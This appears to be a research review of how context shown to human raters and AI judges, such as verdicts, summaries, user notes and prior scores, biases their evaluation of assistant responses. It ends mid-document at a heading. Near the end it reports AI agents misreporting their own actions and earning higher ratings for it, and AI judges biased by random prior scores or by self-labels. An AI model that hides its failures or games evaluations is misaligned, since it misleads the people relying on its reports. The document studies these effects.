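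The researchers focused on 280 sentences where the assistant's confidence was low. Its verdict was right on only 60.5% of these, so raters who always followed it would often have been wrong. One group of raters worked without the assistant, and nine other groups saw different parts of its work. The groups averaged 72 people, and nobody took part in more than one. They compared the raters' answers with labels from people trained to check facts.

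Jain and colleagues measured raters' accuracy separately for sentences the assistant got right and sentences it got wrong. They define over-reliance as a fall in accuracy, compared with unaided raters, when the assistant is wrong. Under-reliance is how often raters still make a mistake when the assistant is right. The table combines the versions that gave reasoning but no verdict. "Higher" and "lower" mean significantly different from unaided raters.

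| What raters saw | Accuracy when the assistant was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3%, higher | 64.0%, no clear change |
| Quotations and reasoning, no verdict | Higher | No clear change |
| Verdict | Higher | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Higher | Lower |
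| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86%, higher | Lower |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84%, higher | Lower |
| Two opposing arguments | No clear change | No clear change |

Search results with selected quotations were the only kind of help that significantly raised overall accuracy, from 67.3% to 73.3%. They helped when the assistant was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Search results alone had no measurable effect, so selecting useful passages probably mattered.

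Adding reasoning and a verdict raised accuracy further when the assistant was right, but misled people when it was wrong. Overall accuracy with that combination was 69.8%. If x is the accuracy on sentences that the assistant got wrong, then

0.605 × 86 + 0.395 × x = 69.8

which makes x about 45%. Raters therefore gained about 15 percentage points when the assistant was right and lost about 16 when it was wrong. This is strong evidence of over-reliance, because everyone could research the sentence online, and unaided raters got most of these sentences right.

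As a rough estimate from these figures, showing the verdict would work better than showing quotations alone once the assistant was right more than about 74% of the time, if raters kept reacting in the same way. The researchers did find that quotations were not the most helpful option on sentences where the assistant was more confident. But if raters saw the verdict, their mistakes would increasingly be the assistant's own, which is a serious problem if people are hired to catch those mistakes.

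A verdict alone, or reasoning without a verdict, may still anchor raters, even though neither produced a clear change. When the assistant was wrong, accuracy was lower in all these versions. The largest fall, roughly eight points based on the published coefficients, just missed statistical significance, and groups of about 70 people were too small to rule out a real effect of that size. Reasoning can also give away the verdict, since it explains whether each claim in the sentence is accurate.

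The opposing arguments came from two runs of the assistant, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't. They didn't cause over-reliance, but they didn't help when the assistant was right either. Overall accuracy was slightly below that of unaided raters. This version had twice as much text as any other, and the researchers suspect that many people ignored it.

The measure of over-reliance also has a problem. It sorts sentences by whether the assistant's final verdict was correct, even for groups that never saw the verdict. The assistant could find good quotations and still draw the wrong conclusion, so the "wrong" sentences may include some where the quotations helped. Misleading quotations might therefore have done more harm than the table suggests.

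The results also changed as raters gained experience. In a later round, people from the same pool had become better at the task, and those working without help judged 74.1% of the 280 sentences correctly. Quotations no longer helped, and raters who saw everything, including the verdict and confidence, scored only 70.0%. Evaluators therefore can't assume that information that helps new raters will still help after a few weeks.

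### Context without a verdict

A conversation summary or a stated goal usually leaves the rater to decide whether the response is good, so it is more like the quotations that Jain and colleagues tested than the assistant's verdict. But a model-written summary is also a retelling, like the assistant's reasoning, and it can settle the question without obviously doing so. The GPT-4 summary that reported that the user had already seen *The Notebook* left the rater little to decide about usefulness.

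The agreement figures in *Context Does Matter* are only weak evidence of whether raters anchor. If a shared text pulled all the raters towards the same answer, agreement should have risen, as it did with GPT-4's suggested themes. But GPT-4's statement of the user's need didn't raise agreement for either question, which suggests that it didn't push the raters towards one label. It may still have misled them, since people can agree on a wrong description of what the user wants and disagree about whether a film fits it.

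Showing raters the user's own message did raise agreement, but they may have been learning from it, since it contained real preferences. *Contextualized Evaluations* shows little sign of strong anchoring either, but its facts about the user probably gave raters no obvious answer to follow. In both studies, the researchers tried to supply accurate context. No raters saw false context that they had the means to reject, so we can't tell from the results whether raters anchored on the context or learned from it.

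The user's reply is different because it can contain the user's own judgment of the response. A rater who adopts that judgment is learning from it when rating usefulness, but is making an error much like anchoring when rating relevance.

Information can change ratings even when it contains no verdict and has no bearing on the question. Eickhoff showed workers each document's age, its length and an unexplained random number called the "k-Index". When all three values were present, workers called 59% of the documents relevant, about the same as when the fields weren't shown. When the fields read "unknown", the share fell to 44%, regardless of whether the documents were actually relevant.

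The blanks apparently made people doubt the document. An evaluator who shows raters a form with "user's goal: unknown" could lower the ratings in the same way. Eickhoff suggests leaving out any field whose value may be missing. The effect would matter most when only some responses have context, because their ratings would no longer be comparable with the rest.

### Remedies with human raters

One precaution is to ask people for their own rating before they see any help. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance on AI advice, but they didn't test it themselves. It should work well for checking facts, where people can do their own research before giving a rating.

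Asking for a rating before showing more information could backfire when raters have little to base it on, as another of Eickhoff's experiments shows. Workers first saw only a document's age, length and k-Index and had to judge whether it was relevant. They then saw the title and text and could change their answer. Their first answers were right 49% of the time, no better than guessing, and their final answers were right 67% of the time. Workers who saw everything at once were right 81% of the time.

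Suppose some workers simply kept their first answer and the rest judged as well as those who saw everything at once. If s is the share who kept their answer, then

0.49 × s + 0.81 × (1 − s) = 0.67

and s is about 0.44. So the result is what one would expect if workers had never reconsidered 44% of their labels. When Eickhoff reversed the order, showing the text first and the three fields afterwards, accuracy was as high as in a single stage.

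The biased labels also distorted comparisons between search systems. In the larger test, Eickhoff ranked systems by labels from two-stage workers, and the correlation with the experts' ranking was between 0.53 and 0.72 across eight sets of systems. With ordinary crowd labels, it was between 0.74 and 0.93. Thomas, Kazai and colleagues consider his experiments extreme cases because he designed the tasks to produce these biases. Few evaluators would ask for a relevance label before showing the document.

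Evaluators may well ask for a usefulness score before raters know anything about the user. That score would be largely a guess, and some raters would stick to it after reading the user's goal. It makes more sense to show raters the facts they need, ask for a rating, and only then show them another rater's score or an AI judge's verdict. Evaluators who want ratings both with and without the user's goal can use separate groups of raters, as Siro and colleagues did with the user's reply.

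Warnings and labels have not stopped raters from following AI suggestions. Jain and colleagues told raters several times that the assistant could be wrong and its evidence misleading, but those who saw a verdict with reasoning still followed it too often. Every group that had the assistant's help also received the warnings, so the experiment can't show whether raters would have over-relied on it more without them. In Schroeder and colleagues' study, annotators accepted at least 81% of GPT-4's themes by majority vote, even when the screen labeled them as AI suggestions.

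Paying raters for accuracy didn't solve the problem either. Jain and colleagues offered a bonus equal to an hour's pay to people who got at least 80% of their answers right. On the sentences the assistant got wrong, the bonus raised unaided raters' accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1%. But raters who saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict still did much worse than unaided raters who could earn the same bonus, so they apparently weren't following the assistant just to save effort.

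Schroeder and colleagues suggest showing people how confident the model is, or offering alternatives instead of a single set of labels. They didn't test either idea, and the DeepMind results cast some doubt on both. Showing confidence alongside a verdict didn't prevent over-reliance, and showing the two opposing arguments prevented it only in a version that didn't help anyone. Alternatives might work better when they are short, such as two possible labels with a quotation for each.

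Changes to the layout and the order of tasks are easy to make but may not help much. In the chatbot study, the reference reply raised the mean by 14 points when both questions shared a screen and by 8 when each had its own, but that difference could be due to differences between small groups of workers. A warm-up of about ten practice items might reduce the influence of the first rating, judging by how quickly that influence faded at Bing, but the practice items would need to vary in quality. Draws, Rieger and colleagues warn in *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* that researchers don't notice such biases unless they specifically check for them.

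The best-supported remedy is to show raters the material behind a verdict but not the verdict itself. For an AI response, this could mean showing the passage where the user states a condition, or a source that confirms a claim, without an AI judge's score. Evaluators who need model suggestions to get through a large data set can have people label a random sample without seeing the suggestions, then score the model against that sample. This keeps the model's suggestions from influencing the labels used to score it.

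## Do raters reward the response that fits the context or the one that serves the user?

Even raters who resist anchoring can prefer the wrong response. Evaluators want to know how useful a response is to the user, but raters judge it against the context they are given. Context matching means rating a response by how well it fits that context, even where the context misstates or omits what the user needs.

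Outside raters often disagree with the people they stand in for. But none of these studies can show whether context matching causes the disagreement, because none varies what raters know about a user whose own judgment was recorded. The disagreement could also come from carelessness, different standards, or things that only the user experienced.

### A good fit to the wrong note

In the invented film conversation, the user asks for a dramatic love story made after 2000. Suppose raters see a note about this request, and the note can go wrong in four ways.

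| Problem | What the rater reads | What the user wants | Response that fits the note | Response that serves the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | A love story made before 2000 | One made after 2000 | *Titanic* (1997) | *Pride & Prejudice* (2005) |
| Incomplete | A dramatic love story made after 2000 | The same, but with no deaths, because the user is grieving | *The Notebook* (2004) fits as well as any | *Pride & Prejudice* |
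| Out of date | A dramatic love story made after 2000 | A comedy, after a change of mind | *The Notebook* | *Crazy, Stupid, Love* (2011) |
| Badly weighted | A love story, sad, made after 2000 | Above all a good cry, with the date only a rough preference | A mildly sad film from 2005 | *Titanic* |

If the note is accurate and complete, the response that fits it also serves the user, so the ratings would be the same whether raters judged how well a response fit the note or how well it served the user.

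A rater who can also read the conversation may notice a wrong date or a change of mind. Omissions are harder to catch because nothing looks wrong. Workers in the film study complained that GPT-4's summaries lost the user's emotion. If a summary leaves out the user's grief, a rater has no reason to mark down *The Notebook*, which ends with a death. People also leave things out when they write such notes. *Mix and Match* (2018), a study of crowd workers as search judges, points out that written descriptions of a search topic are useful but never complete.

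Everything in the badly weighted note is true. The user did mention the date, but listing it alongside the wish for a good cry makes the two look equally important. The date is also much easier to check, so a rater can quickly reject *Titanic* for being three years too old.

Unlike anchoring, context matching doesn't require the rater to be biased. Under the bound that Pitis and colleagues derived, a rater can judge perfectly for the assumed situation and still be wrong by the whole difference between that situation and the true one, so more careful raters would follow a bad note more faithfully.

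### When the supplied context is the right standard

Evaluators have good reason to specify the user's need in writing. Without a shared description, each rater imagines a different user, so differences in ratings reflect both the responses and the users imagined. With a written description, all raters judge responses against the same need, and other researchers can repeat the test.

An invented user may also have no needs beyond the stated context. The person who asks about coffee in *Contextualized Evaluations* has hypertension because GPT-4o selected that answer. This person has no other illnesses or unstated preferences for a response to overlook, so a response can be useful to them only by fitting the context.

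That reply holds when the evaluator wants to know whether a system follows stated conditions. A response that ignores the hypertension fails that test, whatever real coffee drinkers would think of it. But the reply doesn't hold when someone uses the same ratings to claim that real users would prefer one system. Even for an invented user, a list of conditions usually doesn't specify how much each one matters, so raters have to decide.

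Another defence, which search research supports, is that wrong ratings can still produce the right ranking of systems. For *Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025), two new annotators judged every topic in a search test from 2019. They often disagreed with the official judges, yet the ranking of the search systems stayed stable. Cleverdon had reported similar stability by about 1970, and Voorhees did in 2000.

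Mistakes in the notes don't change how systems rank if they affect all systems equally. Suppose raters compare two systems on 100 requests, and the notes are wrong about the user in 20 of them. Each system wins 40 of the other 80. If neither system saw the notes, a wrong note is as likely to favour one as the other, so the two systems still win about equally often.

Now suppose system A receives the notes and follows them, while system B uses the conversation to work out what the user actually needs. Raters who judge responses by how well they match the notes prefer A on all 20 disputed requests, so A wins by 60 to 40, although the users would have preferred B by the same margin. Judging by fit with the context is therefore most dangerous when a system has the same flawed context as its raters.

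### People who wrote the search and people who only read it

For decades, search researchers have compared raters' judgments with those of the people who needed the information. *Relevance assessment* (Bailey, Craswell and colleagues, 2008) used search topics that science communicators at CSIRO, Australia's national research organisation, had written from their own work. "Gold" judges were task experts who had written the topics, "silver" judges were task experts who hadn't, and "bronze" judges had neither written the topics nor had expertise in the task.

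The three groups agreed poorly. Gold and silver judges both knew the task, so their disagreement suggests that expertise alone isn't enough to know what someone else was looking for. Low agreement could also be noise, since even judges with identical needs sometimes disagree. The small but consistent shifts in the search systems' scores and rankings are better evidence of a real difference. Bailey and colleagues concluded that bronze judges may not be able to replace people who know the topic and the task.

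The organisers of the next year's test responded by giving outside judges more to read. *Overview of the TREC 2008 Enterprise Track* (Balog, Thomas and colleagues, 2008) describes topics taken from real emails to CSIRO's enquiries staff. One search query was "selenium soil". The email behind it asked for a current address, or a way to reach the group that had studied selenium as a soil additive for sheep health. A judge who reads the email knows that a contact page might be the best result, when the query alone would have led them to look for soil science.

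Judges also saw the reply the staff had sent, with links to any CSIRO pages it mentioned. This gave them a lot of context, but a judge could simply look for the linked pages and mark down a better page that the staff had missed.

System rankings based on different judges' labels had a Kendall's tau of 0.92, where 1 means the same order. That figure overstates the judges' agreement, because 24 of the 67 judged topics had only one group of judges, whose labels were used in every ranking. CSIRO had no staff available to judge pages that year, so Balog and colleagues could show that labels from different outsiders produced similar rankings, but not that the extra reading had brought outsiders' judgments closer to those of insiders.

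*How evaluator domain expertise affects search result relevance judgments* (Kinney and colleagues, 2008) provides more direct evidence for stated needs. It compared general raters with experts in the subject of each query. According to the literature review in *On the Ordering of Pooled Web Pages, Gold Assessments, and Bronze Assessments* (Sakai, Tao and colleagues, 2023), the general raters' labels were shallow and inaccurate, but improved when the raters read "intent statements" written by experts.

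So a good statement of need can help, but the raters were compared with experts, who hadn't typed the queries either. If the experts misunderstood what a searcher wanted, general raters who read their statements would have appeared to improve by adopting the same misunderstanding. Chouldechova and Mease avoided this problem at Google by comparing raters with the searchers. According to Sakai and colleagues, searchers were more reliable than others at choosing the better page of results for their own queries.

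Users also make mistakes when judging what meets their own needs. Sakai and colleagues wrote the topics for a new collection, then judged 10,333 pairs of topics and web pages. Two outside judges also labelled every pair. The outsiders accepted more pages as relevant, which looked like leniency. But when the researchers rechecked pages that only the outsiders had accepted, they decided that almost half were relevant. They probably knew that these pages were in dispute, which may have made them more willing to change their minds. Even so, a single quick label from the user is an imperfect standard, and some apparent errors in outsiders' ratings are actually the user's mistakes.

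### Outside raters and real users of AI assistants

A relevant web page may suit many people, but satisfaction with an assistant depends more on the individual. In *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution*, annotators read 100 conversations with an assistant that guides people through recipes and home repairs, and they gave lower average ratings than the users had. The researchers chose 20 conversations for each user rating from 1 to 5. To measure agreement, they counted ratings of 1 and 2 as negative and the rest as positive.

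The annotators agreed with each other on 80% of the conversations (kappa 0.59) but with the users on 61% (kappa 0.22). Marking every conversation positive would have matched the users 60% of the time, since 60 of the 100 users had given a positive rating.

The annotators had the whole conversation, but they couldn't see the kitchen or the finished dish, or know what the user had hoped for. Their ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.24 with the users' ratings. Across all of the roughly 5,000 rated conversations, a simple measure of how far the user got through the task had a similar correlation, 0.26, although that sample had a different mix of ratings.

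The sample makes the annotators look worse than they might in ordinary use. Most real ratings cluster at 1 and 5, so a sample with equal numbers at every level contains unusually many lukewarm conversations, which are harder to judge. The researchers also compare the annotators' average of 2.7 with a user average of 3.4, but 3.4 is the average for all rated conversations. The sample has 20 conversations at each level, so its user average is 3.0, and the annotators were about 0.3 points stricter than users, not 0.7.

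Outsiders did better in a test with clearer cases. Hong and colleagues asked three experts, each with at least three years' experience in customer service call centres, to guess whether users had reacted positively or negatively to an AI assistant's response. Each group of 50 cases was split evenly between the two reactions, so random guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The experts were right 68%, 74% and 66% of the time, though with so few cases each figure could be off by about 13 points.

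The difficulty may be greater than these figures suggest. Hong and colleagues used AI models to select cases in which the user's reaction was credible and the problem serious, which removed many of the puzzling cases. Professional dialogue raters still misjudged roughly three users in ten.

The experts recognised 72% to 76% of the negative reactions. Judging from the overall scores, two of them recognised only about 56% to 64% of the positive ones, so these two were too strict more often than too generous. The annotators of the recipe conversations were also too strict, but the outside judges in Sakai and colleagues' study were more generous than the topic writers. Because the direction of the error varies, an evaluator can't correct for it by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

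A note about the user's goal may miss common reasons for dissatisfaction. Claude Opus 4.7 sorted 1,000 negative cases and attributed 34% to wordiness or repetition, 25% to an incomplete task and 12% to a misunderstanding of what the user wanted. The note would help a rater spot a misunderstanding, but it would rarely mention that the user hates long answers, and a long answer can more easily cover every condition in the note. These labels are an outsider's guesses, since the users didn't explain their reactions.

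### Raters and a simulated user who knows the whole task

Real users seldom write down everything they want, so *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) simulated users whose full needs were known. It used 74 tasks for AI agents that operate a web browser, such as booking a stay or comparing products. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra played 44 characters who differed in age, education, income and other attributes. For each character, the model was given the original task, requested it in the character's own words and rated the result from 1 to 5.

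Two people then rated 990 results from 22 of the tasks on the same scale. They read the dialogue, the agent's answer, the titles and addresses of the open web pages, and the character's profile if there was one. The researchers told them not to consult the original task. A separate copy of GPT-5.6-terra also rated the results. The table shows how often each person gave exactly the same score, along with a form of kappa that penalises large differences more than small ones.

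| Compared with | Person 1 | Person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The simulated user, when the agent delivered its result | 37.5% (0.37) | 37.3% (0.44) |
| The simulated user, after learning what had changed on the website | 32.1% (0.33) | 36.4% (0.30) |
| The outside AI judge, when the agent delivered its result | 48.6% (0.52) | 58.2% (0.60) |

At delivery, the human raters' scores were within one point of the simulated user's about four times in five, but they agreed more with the outside judge's. Li and colleagues explain that the raters and the judge both assessed the result from outside the conversation, while the simulated user rated it against the full need.

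The outside judge had also seen the original task, so knowledge of the need can't be the whole explanation. But its instructions were different. The researchers told it to judge the agent by what the character had said and who the character was, which is close to what they asked the people to do. Raters may agree because they apply the same standard, even if one knows more.

The outside judge's scores are consistent with context matching. When the agent had received the original task word for word, successful attempts at actions such as sending an email outscored failed ones 65% of the time, counting ties as half. When a character had reworded the task, this fell to 56%, barely better than chance. On tasks that involved finding information, the correlation between the judge's score and the share of requirements met also fell, from 0.56 to 0.33. The judge apparently gave credit for serving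 the character's version of the request, even when the agent had missed parts of the original task.

But the original task wasn't always what the character wanted. Some characters asked the agent to prepare a draft and stop so they could review it. The automatic check counted these stops as failures because the agent hadn't sent the email or placed the order. In these cases, the judge may have been right to ignore the original task.

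The simulated users themselves ended up rating agents that had obeyed them lower than agents that had got the task wrong. In 138 attempts at an action, the agent had correctly stopped where the user had asked it to. The users gave these attempts an average of 3.69 at delivery, but lowered it to 1.86 after learning that nothing on the website had changed, even though they could still see the original instruction. The average for other failed attempts fell only from 3.25 to 2.42.

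This is the closest any of these studies comes to showing context matching, with a written goal overriding what the user had asked for. But the rater was an AI model, and the researchers didn't run a version in which it learned about the website without seeing the original instruction. The scores might have dropped just because the rater learned that nothing had happened.

The ratings also show that meeting every listed requirement may not be enough to earn a high score. Among 646 attempts that fully completed a character's task, 62.7% received the top score and 25.9% received 3 or less. With the original wording and no character profile, those shares were 84.1% and 9.5%. Part of the difference may come from the profile, which gives a rater more to object to. In one case, a busy user wanted a simple dinner from a shop's buy-one-get-one offers. The agent suggested pork chops or steak, with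 bacon or sausage, and met three of the four requirements. A rater with a checklist could easily have given that answer a good score, but the user gave it 2 out of 5 and complained about the list of options.

Simulated users are a poor substitute for real ones in some respects. Li and colleagues cite a comparison with 451 people in which simulated users were wordier and more polite, and explained more of what they wanted at the start. Real users may leave more unsaid, so outside raters could miss more of what they want.

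### What raters of film conversations have in common

Much of the evidence on added context comes from film conversations that don't include the users' own ratings. Müller and colleagues found a reliability of 0.67 for an average of about five usefulness ratings, but this can't show whether the people looking for films would have agreed with those ratings.

Reliability does limit validity. If the errors are random, a rating can't correlate with anything more strongly than the square root of its reliability. The average of five usefulness ratings has a reliability of 0.67, so its correlation with the users' true opinions could be at most about 0.82. For a single rating, with a reliability of 0.28, the limit is 0.53. The actual correlations could be much lower, as they were for the recipe conversations.

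More raters would raise the limit. With ten per conversation, the same formula gives a reliability of about 0.80, but adding raters wouldn't correct a misreading they all share.

Müller and colleagues found a halo effect, in which one overall impression influences many scores, in three groups of qualities. The first group included usefulness, accuracy, response quality, understanding, ease of use and transparency. Satisfaction, trust and the intention to use or buy formed another close group, and control, adaptability and attentiveness formed the third. Humanness, rapport, novelty and two other qualities were more separate, but raters were less consistent about some of them, with an averaged reliability of 0.41 for humanness and 0.47 for rapport.

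It makes sense that usefulness went with accuracy, since a rater who doesn't know what helped the user can still see whether the recommendation seems to fit the request, and may judge usefulness by that. Similarly, in Siro and colleagues' study, raters who didn't see the user's reply gave almost the same scores for relevance and usefulness. If raters judge usefulness by fit whenever they lack better evidence, giving them a statement of the user's need would strengthen the habit by making fit easier to see.

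Workers could have given similar scores across qualities for other reasons. They typically took 23 minutes for ten conversations, or about 140 seconds to read each one and answer 18 questions. At that pace, many people would form one opinion and repeat it. Good conversations may also be good in several ways at once, and the film seekers themselves might have given equally uniform scores. Without their ratings, we can't tell how much of the similarity is due to the workers' error.

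### What a model would learn from these ratings

None of these studies trained a response model on ratings that people made with supplementary context. We have to infer the likely results from related experiments, starting with those on models that learn to predict ratings.

A model trained on labels adopts the standard behind them. Hong and colleagues trained an AI judge on about 17,000 responses with explicit feedback from the users themselves. It predicted users' reactions correctly 77.2% of the time, compared with 75.3% for the best model without this training. It recognised more of the negative reactions (72.4% against 61.5%) but fewer of the positive ones (82.1% against 89.1%). If the labels came from raters who rewarded fit to a note, the same process should make a judge better at detecting mismatches with the note. A response model that learned from this judge would then get better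 at satisfying notes, whether or not they were accurate.

The outcome also depends on whether the training data includes the notes. Developers might show raters a description of the user but keep only the request, the responses and the choice for training. The model would then learn which response wins on average across the users in the notes. In the earlier coffee example, a plain list of benefits is the better choice if 30% of the people asking have hypertension, and the response with a long warning is better if 40% do. If the real share is 30% but 40% of the notes mention hypertension, the model would learn to give everyone the warning, even if every rater chose correctly for the user described.

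A model can also learn the raters' quirks. Müller and colleagues warn that an AI judge that closely matches single human ratings has probably fitted noise. By the calculation above, a judge that perfectly predicted raters' average view of a conversation's usefulness would have a correlation of only about 0.53 with one person's ratings. A higher correlation would mean the judge had learned something about that person.

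This may already be happening in search. *Variations in Relevance Judgments* treats the new annotators' labels as if they came from a search system and scores them against the official judges' labels. Neither group had written the queries. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, a realistic upper limit was about 0.81, because people interpret the same topic differently. The best search systems are now indistinguishable from human judges on that test. A system that scores well above the limit is more likely to have learned the official judges' preferences than to have improved at finding what people need.

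Tailoring a response to a description of the user can also make it worse at the task. Li and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, the character's profile along with the request. Its answers became longer for experts and shorter for older users, as one might expect from the profiles. On information-finding tasks, the share of requirements it met fell by 2.7 percentage points overall and by 7 points for older users. The shorter answers may have suited those users better in other ways, but a rater who checked only whether the style matched the profile would not have noticed that the answers met fewer requirements.

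Ratings from the users themselves wouldn't depend on a note, but they can also reward the wrong behavior. Excluding cases where the agent stopped at the user's request, simulated users rated failed actions 3.47 on average when the agent misreported what it had done and 3.13 when it reported accurately. Training on those ratings would reward a model for hiding its failures.

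## Does added context affect AI judges in the same way?

The effects are only partly the same. Like people, AI judges often move towards the scores, labels and reference answers they are shown. But the size of the shift varies widely between models, and the same context can push two judges in opposite directions. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, where people and AI judges received the same facts about the user, the AI judges changed their choices more than the people did.

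### How context reaches an AI judge

An AI judge receives the scoring instructions, the user's request, the response and any added context as text in a prompt. In *Can Small Language Models Handle Context-Summarized Multi-Turn Customer-Service QA?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored customer service replies from a prompt containing a summary of the conversation, the customer's question, the new reply and a reference reply for guidance. The judge got all four every time, so its scores can't show how the summary affected its judgments.

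An evaluator can send the same response to a model twice, once with the context and once without, and the first score won't affect the second. Human raters may remember their first score, which is one reason to split them into groups.

Developers use AI judges to score far more responses than people could read, to select responses for people to check, and to provide the reward in model training. If added context changes a judge's scores, it can affect the data or the trained model without anyone noticing.

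### An earlier score in the prompt

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested how including the score from an earlier round in the prompt affects AI judges. They had GPT-5.2 write 20 answers of moderate to good quality, five each in summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual questions. Eight models then scored the answers from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark.

In the plain version, the judge saw the task, the answer and the scoring guide. A second version added that the answer was a revision. A third also gave an attempt number and a "prior score", which the researchers drew at random from 0 to 3.99. The answers were the same in every version, and the random score carried no information about them. The researchers ran 100 calls for each combination of model, answer, version and randomness setting, for a total of 192,000. The table compares the version with a prior score to the plain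 version.

| Judge | Change in average score | Change in share of answers that passed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

Only the last model's change in score could be zero, given the uncertainty. Scores on code review hardly changed, while scores on the other three kinds of task fell by about 0.3 on average.

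The judges could not have known that the earlier score was random. A person who hears that a colleague gave a draft 2.7 might also reasonably look harder for faults. All the earlier scores were also below the pass mark, so the drop could reflect general harshness towards rejected work.

If the judges were anchoring, their scores should depend on the number they saw. On one summary, GPT-4.1 averaged 4.25 without an earlier score and 3.82 with one, and the earlier scores averaged 2.48. In a simple model of anchoring, the earlier score therefore has a weight of 0.43 / (4.25 − 2.48), or about 0.24. Each extra point in the earlier score also raised the new score by 0.27, close to the 0.24 that the anchoring model predicts. In the wheel of fortune experiment, the number on the wheel had a weight of about 0.36 for people, though they were estimating an unfamiliar fact.

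Kapetanovic and colleagues suggest that the presence of a low earlier score may matter more than its value. They cite a creative writing answer for which the first digit of GPT-4.1's score changed from 5 to 4, whatever the earlier score was. But the average was 4.36, so the scores had decimals, and this analysis used only the first digit. If the earlier score had a weight of 0.25, earlier scores of 1.0 and 3.9 would produce new scores of about 4.0 and 4.7, which both start with 4.

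The researchers tried two remedies on the summary. Asking GPT-4.1 to work through the criteria step by step increased the drop from 0.43 to 0.63, and telling it to disregard earlier scores still produced a drop of 0.46. Step-by-step analysis raised the score to 4.46 when there was no earlier score, but otherwise made almost no difference.

The warning worked better when the model had to choose a category. GPT-4.1 assigned one of three labels to 441 cases that people had already labeled, taken from a system that checks messaging campaigns. When the researchers supplied a wrong earlier label for 219 of these cases, accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% with or without the wrong labels. A warning can therefore work, but an evaluator would need to test it on their own task, and it is safer to leave out the earlier verdict.

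Some developers deliberately put a score in the judge's prompt. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes adding a scored example from another request so that the judge uses the scale more consistently, much as Santhanam and colleagues did with human raters.

### Anchors in factual estimates

Two studies from 2025 have models estimate facts instead of judging responses, which makes it easier to vary the anchor.

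Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, looked at the probabilities behind the answers. A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and a single reply can hide a change in the others. He asked six small open models about shares of United Nations membership, such as the percentage of Asian countries, after mentioning either 10 or 65. He then calculated the average of all answers from 0% to 100%, weighted by their probabilities:

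expected answer = sum of (each percentage × its probability)

The higher anchor usually raised the models' expected answer. The typical difference was about 7 percentage points, compared with 20 for people in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment. The comparison is rough because the human figure comes from a single question. The largest model tested was Llama 2 7B, and the others were Phi-2, Gemma 2B, Falcon-RW 1B, GPT-Neo 125M and GPT-2. All are far weaker than the models that evaluators now use as judges.

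Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, built a set of 100 questions called SynAnchors and tested 11 models on it. For 60 questions, the model first had to say whether the answer was higher or lower than a given number, such as whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords. The other 40 questions followed an irrelevant statement. For example, a question about a pelican's weight came after a statement about a slot machine stopping on 114.

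By the researchers' criteria, anchors affected the answers to between 22% and 61% of the questions, depending on the model. Small versions of Qwen and Llama were affected most, and GPT-4o was at 27%. The two reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were affected least (25% for DeepSeek-R1 and 22% for Qwen3-235B). They were also among the most capable models in the test, so reasoning may not be the only cause of their lower rates.

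None of the remedies removed the effect. The most promising was having the model state its own standard for the estimate before answering. This reduced the share of affected questions from 35% to 25% for Llama 3.1 8B, but left it at about 40% for Qwen2.5 7B. Giving Llama background knowledge raised that share to 51%.

This seems to conflict with the finding that step-by-step analysis made GPT-4.1's scores drop further. Reasoning about fjords can bring in other facts that compete with the anchor, but when a judge starts from the premise that an answer has already failed, its reasoning may focus on explaining the failure. This explanation is a guess, since the GPT-4.1 result comes from a single answer.

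Together, these studies tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, along with many smaller or older models. A later experiment on other people's replies included GPT-5.4-mini. None of the studies tested the leading models of late 2026. Larger models were generally less prone to anchoring on SynAnchors, but Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the biggest drop among the eight judges, so newer judges need to be tested separately.

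### Reference answers and other people's replies

AI judges can follow a wrong reference answer or ignore it. In *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026), four AI judges checked the values that AI agents had entered when using software tools. When the researchers changed only one value in the reference text from right to wrong, the judges accepted 15 to 57 percentage points fewer correct values and 20 to 58 points more wrong ones on two of three benchmarks.

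*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found the opposite problem with factual questions. When the researchers replaced the correct answer in the reference with a wrong one, judges often graded by their prior knowledge instead of the reference. Common changes to the prompt didn't fix this.

The difference probably depends on what the model learned in training. It may have learned the answer to a factual question, but not the right value for one particular task. A note about a user is more like the task-specific value, because the model has no other information about that person. An AI judge would probably follow a false note unless the conversation clearly contradicted it.

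Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, tested whether seeing other people's replies changes how AI judges score an answer. AI models answered questions, read replies from six invented people and answered again. Six judges then scored the same final answers with and without seeing those replies. Mistral 7B gave higher scores when all six people were right and lower scores when all six were wrong. Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini did the reverse, perhaps because a decent answer looks better next to six bad ones. Averaging the scores of such judges could hide the effect entirely.

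When the judges were given the correct answer, the gap between their scores for known right and wrong answers grew from 1.6 to 3.3 points on a five-point scale. But the "right" answer they scored was the same text they had been given, so they only had to notice that the two matched.

Even a label naming the author can change an AI judge's scores. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that many judges gave higher scores to work labelled as their own and lower scores to work labelled as another model's, regardless of who produced it.

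### User profiles

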